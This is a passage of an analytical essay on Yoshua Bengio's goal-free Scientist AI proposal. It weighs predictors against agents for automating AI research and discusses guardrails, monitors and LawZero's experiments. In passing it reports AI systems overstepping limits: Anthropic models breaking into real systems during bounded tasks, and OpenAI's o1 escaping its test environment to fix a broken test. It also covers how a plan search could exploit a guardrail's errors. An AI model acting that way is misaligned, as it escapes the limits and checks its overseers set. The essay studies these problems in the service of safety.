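The agent could still be in the Predictor's parameters rather than in any theory it outputs. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an agent would have to produce many coordinated errors while keeping its explanations consistent enough to avoid a high training error. This reply again depends on the unproved assumptions about C and R.

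They also admit that a network may contain knowledge that never appears in its output. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the proposal, Bengio argues that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal knowledge it contains.) But withholding could still cause harm if the system left out the reason an experiment was dangerous.

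### Requests for a plan

People can turn a system that answers questions into an agent by asking it what an expert would do next to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A short program could run this loop without anyone watching. Although the goal would come from the user, the usual dangers of agents, such as resistance to being shut down, could return.

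Bengio saw this in 2023, when he named the network that answers questions "AI Agent". The 2025 paper proposes that a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm from each question and answer and block the dangerous ones. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues would also forbid questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. They think these limits may be enough for safe public use, but offer no proof. A user could instead ask a series of factual questions about which chemicals react with each other, without mentioning an expert.

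The ban would also rule out useful requests, since a scientist who asks how to test a theory is asking for a plan. The 2026 design therefore allows agents, but puts their goals in the scaffold, where people can read them. According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes that the same honest predictor can drive a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. But the 2026 theorem does not cover agents built on the Predictor, so their safety would need a separate argument.

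## Whether AI without goals could replace agents in AI research

An AI company that took Bengio's warning literally would stop using agents to build its next model and use a goal-free AI instead. Such an AI could do much of the thinking in AI research, but people would have to go back to writing the code and running the experiments, which agents now do well. Bengio therefore also wants to build an agent around the goal-free predictor. That could recover much of the lost speed, but nobody has shown that the agent would be as safe as the predictor alone.

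### What a predictor could do at each stage

Take the team that gained two points in mathematics by training on easy problems first. A goal-free predictor could help at every stage of the project, but a person or an agent would still have to do the rest:

| Stage | What the predictor could do | What somebody else would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Studying earlier work | Estimate which published claims are true | Decide which questions matter |
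| Forming hypotheses | Propose explanations for the gain and estimate how probable each is | Choose which explanation to pursue |
| Designing experiments | Estimate how much each experiment would reveal | Decide how many chips to spend |
| Writing code | Estimate whether a program is correct | Write, test and repair the program |
| Running experiments | Predict results and likely failures | Start the runs, monitor them and restart them after a crash |
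| Analysing results | Estimate whether the gain is real or luck | Repeat the test if the answer is unclear |

Hypotheses, experiment design and analysis suit a predictor best, because the team mostly needs a judgement on them. Coding is harder to classify. A system that writes one short program on request and then stops is barely an agent. But research code rarely works the first time, so a coding agent runs it, reads the error message, changes something and tries again, perhaps dozens of times in a night. People could run this loop themselves and ask the AI for advice at each step, but they would be far slower.

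Agents have had trouble with these stages too. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with six AI agents, each assigned to part of the research process. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. Agents have since improved at this work. Those that Kirgis and colleagues tested in mid-2026 did all their own engineering, but they ran weak experiments and dropped reasonable ideas too early. If that pattern holds, agents are getting good at engineering, which a predictor can't do, but are still weak at the judgements a predictor is meant to make.

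Current models also lack the well-judged confidence that a predictor would need for designing experiments. *SciPredict*, a test from Scale Labs, measures how well models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The best models were about as accurate as human experts, but their confidence didn't show which predictions were reliable. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70 of 100 yes-or-no experiments. If it is correctly 90% confident about 50 results and 50% confident about the rest, a laboratory can spend its money on the 50 uncertain ones, whereas equal confidence in all 100 would give the laboratory much less guidance on where to start. Scientist AI is supposed to give well-judged probabilities, so a working version could improve on current models.

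### What the restriction would cost

Suppose that researchers spend 40% of their time on hypotheses, experiment design and analysis, and that a goal-free AI does all of this instantly. A 100-day project still needs 60 days of human work, so by Amdahl's law research becomes at most 1.67 times faster. A company with 1,000 researchers that used its training cluster only to answer questions would therefore gain the equivalent of at most 667 more, although the cluster in the earlier illustration could do the work of 900,000.

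The 40% is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that the team runs as many experiments as before. If better advice let the team reach the same result with half the remaining work, the 60 days would shrink to 30 and research would be 3.3 times faster. That gain is large, but far smaller than what hundreds of thousands of AI researchers might achieve.

Restricting research to goal-free AI looks even worse when compared with current practice. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's production code, so a company that switched entirely to goal-free AI would have to give that work back to people. Its research might slow down, and its competitors would probably keep their agents.

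### Karnofsky's case for tools

People argued about this choice long before language models could write software. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that it assumed a very capable AI would be an agent and neglected the alternative of a "tool".

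Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. He said tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out.

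Karnofsky also thought an AI could improve AI without being an agent. He suggested that people could use a tool in a process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces a better tool. If the tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. People could later stop requiring approval for kinds of data collection that had proved safe. He accepted that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of rivals, but he thought this called for security measures to prevent it.

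The weak point in this argument is the comparison with Google Maps. People wrote the rule a route planner uses to score routes, so they know what it measures, but nobody writes the scoring rule inside a large neural network. Leaving out the last step stops the network from acting directly, but it doesn't show that its advice is honest. Bengio's rules for training the Predictor are meant to solve this problem, which Karnofsky largely assumed away in his essay.

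### Gwern's case for agents

The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which mostly argues that people will prefer agents. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The firm then has a strong reason to remove the person, even if the program is worse in some other ways.

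People can also become a source of errors. Gwern describes this in chess tournaments where people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit. AI research had not clearly reached that point by early 2026, when Anthropic's models could rarely improve on its researchers' strong steps.

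Gwern's more original argument is that agents also learn better, because they can choose their own data. Suppose a method works only with enough training data, and the minimum is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 gigabytes. An AI that learns from experiments that each test a random amount needs on the order of 1,000 of them to find the minimum to within a gigabyte or so. If it can choose the amounts, it needs only 10 experiments, because it can always test the middle of the remaining range, and ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

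AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had a similar advantage. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that hadn't come up in the human games.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof is valid, but it compares the best possible systems, not the ones a company can train. It also ignores safety, which is the reason for wanting a tool.

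The argument about data is stronger, but it doesn't require the AI itself to have goals. A few lines of ordinary code can pick the middle of a range, for example. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold, the written program around the Predictor, search databases, run simulations and execute code. The scaffold could use these tools only to make the answer to the current question more accurate, and the Predictor could use the results only as information. People or written rules can also choose real experiments with the Predictor's help.

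The design would exclude training that rewards an AI for what its actions achieve. That could make the AI much less capable, since reinforcement learning produced much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. The Predictor could still learn from proofs and program outputs, so it might recover part of this gain, but nobody knows how much.

### Bounded services

Drexler (2019) noted in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building tests, searching for better model designs and designing chips, and that none of these tasks requires an AI that can do everything. A company could automate each task with a separate service that has a limited job, limited resources and a deadline. Together, the services could improve AI very quickly, even though none of them pursued improvement as its own goal.

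On this view, AI research may produce a general agent that rewrites itself, but it doesn't require one. Drexler expected separate services to be easier to test and to check against each other. He also thought human supervision need not slow basic research much, because a new algorithm has no effect on the world until someone applies it. People could concentrate on supervising the applications.

Drexler's plan would keep far more of the multiplied workforce than a system that only answers questions would, because a service can write and run code. But companies have built less modular systems than he expected. They use copies of one general model for many tasks, so the services share parameters and possibly faults.

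The incidents of 2026 partly support Drexler. Anthropic's models broke into real systems while doing tasks with clear limits, and the company found no sign that they had aims beyond those tasks. So a limited task may help prevent long-term plots, but it doesn't prevent serious harm. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Drexler himself wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

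### Whether a scientist has to act

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a goal-free AI will always be worse at science than one that explores. One reason is that nobody can learn causes from observation alone. Suppose that models trained on easy problems first tend to be better at mathematics. The order may help, or more skilful teams may happen to use it. Finding out requires an experiment that changes only the order.

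A commenter replied that an AI could learn a lot about causes from simple assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that such an AI would only be organising what people already knew. Both have a point, but they overlook the experiments that other people have already run. A predictor can learn about causes from the records of a randomised trial it didn't conduct. Bengio and colleagues also designed the Predictor to answer questions about what would happen if someone took a particular action. Someone other than the AI can run the experiments that new questions require.

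AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how useful an AI can be without being an agent. Biologists use it widely, although it doesn't choose which proteins to study or what to do with the results. But AlphaFold answers one kind of question, and it learned from a large public collection of measured structures. AI researchers have no comparable collection of results from training experiments, and companies keep many of their own results secret.

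Bengio also thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than current models. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that a model that has learned the causes behind its data should do better in unfamiliar situations. That would help in research, where the interesting cases are often unlike anything in the training data. Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable, because AI companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models better. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods. This is a reasonable explanation for their lack of interest, but it isn't evidence that the method works better.

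Honest advice could also lead people back to agents. The critic points out that a good answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to cure it. *Tools want to become agents* gives a more general reason, which is that the best plan makes good use of everything its owner has, and the AI itself is one of the owner's most powerful resources. If a research manager asked for the fastest way to finish a project, "let the AI run it" might be the correct answer. The AI could give that answer without any hidden aim, and the manager might well agree.

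### An agent built around the predictor

Bengio proposes to meet the demand for agents in two steps, the first of which is for LawZero to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. In AI research, an ordinary agent would write the training code, and the Predictor would estimate the chance that each change caused a specified harm, such as weakening a safety test. A company could then keep almost all of its AI workforce. But the agents would be as untrustworthy as before, so safety would depend on the guardrail.

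The next step is to build an agent from the Predictor. A program would use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, then choose the action with the highest probability. Suppose one code change has a 90% chance of working but a 30% chance of breaking a safety rule, while another has a 70% chance of working and a 1% chance of breaking the rule. If the two risks are independent, the chances of working without breaking the rule are 63% and 69%, so the agent would choose the safer change.

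Such an agent would need extra computing power to evaluate many actions. Even if each step took 40 times as much, the cluster that could otherwise do the work of 900,000 researchers could still do the work of 22,500. A company that rejected a goal-free AI as too slow might therefore accept a guarded agent.

The original safety case depended on limiting the system's goals and its ways to act. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* stresses that nobody ever trains the Predictor to act in the world. An agent built around the Predictor, however, has both a goal and ways to act. People can at least inspect the goal, because it is written in code, but it may still be the wrong one, as King Midas's was.

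Choosing among many actions also makes the Predictor's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the agent considers 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 would succeed by breaking a rule. If the Predictor wrongly rates 1 in 200 of those as safe, five harmful plans get through. Because breaking rules is often the easiest way to succeed, these five may score higher than any honest plan. The agent could then choose one of them, even though the Predictor recognised 99.5% of the harmful plans.

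This weakens one of the main arguments for the theorem's assumptions, that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, which are rare. A search for the highest-scoring plan can find whatever errors exist, so they don't have to be coordinated in advance. Checking every step of a long plan would help only if the Predictor didn't make the same mistake at each step.

Bengio sees an advantage in using one model as both agent and guardrail, because the agent has no separate training in which it could learn to fool the guardrail. That would remove a serious problem with current monitors. But if the model fails to recognise some kind of harm, both the agent and the guardrail will miss it.

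In April, Bengio said that with some changes to the training, he could reuse the mathematics behind the Predictor to give an agent the same kind of guarantees. The paper he and his colleagues published in July doesn't prove this, and they warn that their current argument no longer applies if developers train the Predictor on feedback from its own actions. Companies would be tempted to do so because they improve their coding agents in much the same way.

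The July paper's guarantee also covers only a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues have not worked out whether it holds when several interact, as they would in a large automated workforce. An agent would need a safe default action for when the guardrail blocks it, because stopping halfway through changing a live system may leave it broken.

Even a complete proof might not establish that an AI design is safe. Karnofsky's 2012 essay quotes Wei Dai, who drew on the history of cryptography to warn that people may prove a design is safe and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined safety incorrectly. Safety is likely to be harder to define correctly for an agent that can do thousands of different things than for a system that only gives probabilities.

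### Money, experiments and time

LawZero has two ways of testing the idea, according to 80,000 Hours. One is to train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. The other is to train existing open models further to behave like Scientist AI. The second approach is quicker, but the mathematical guarantees don't apply to a model that has already learned to imitate people. The second approach could still show whether a model can become more honest without losing much of its ability.

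The theory is well ahead of the experiments. In July, Bengio and colleagues listed several basic tests as future work, including a test of whether their method of separating claims from facts works in practice. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November, describes the system as still under development. Good results from small models would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that a large model could compete with the best agents.

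LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026. In September, it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will help to set up an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The new funding is several times what LawZero had before and should pay for much larger experiments, but a full-scale competitor to the leading models would cost billions.

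Time may be an even bigger problem. In April, Bengio said LawZero needed to do engineering work and larger demonstrations over the next year or two. This work could last until early 2028, while Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A guardrail made from an existing model could be ready sooner, but it would lack the guarantees that distinguish the proposal.

Bengio accepts that his approach may arrive too late. He argues that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies trying it, and that relying entirely on the companies' current methods would be foolish. This is a good argument for funding LawZero. But if agents can automate a company's research before Scientist AI is ready, the only advice the company can take from it is to wait.

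A large company could speed up the work by adopting the design. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might take the risk, and Bengio found that plausible, though neither named a candidate. LawZero could also save time by having AI agents write more of its code, as its competitors do, but then an untrusted AI would be helping to build the system meant to check it.
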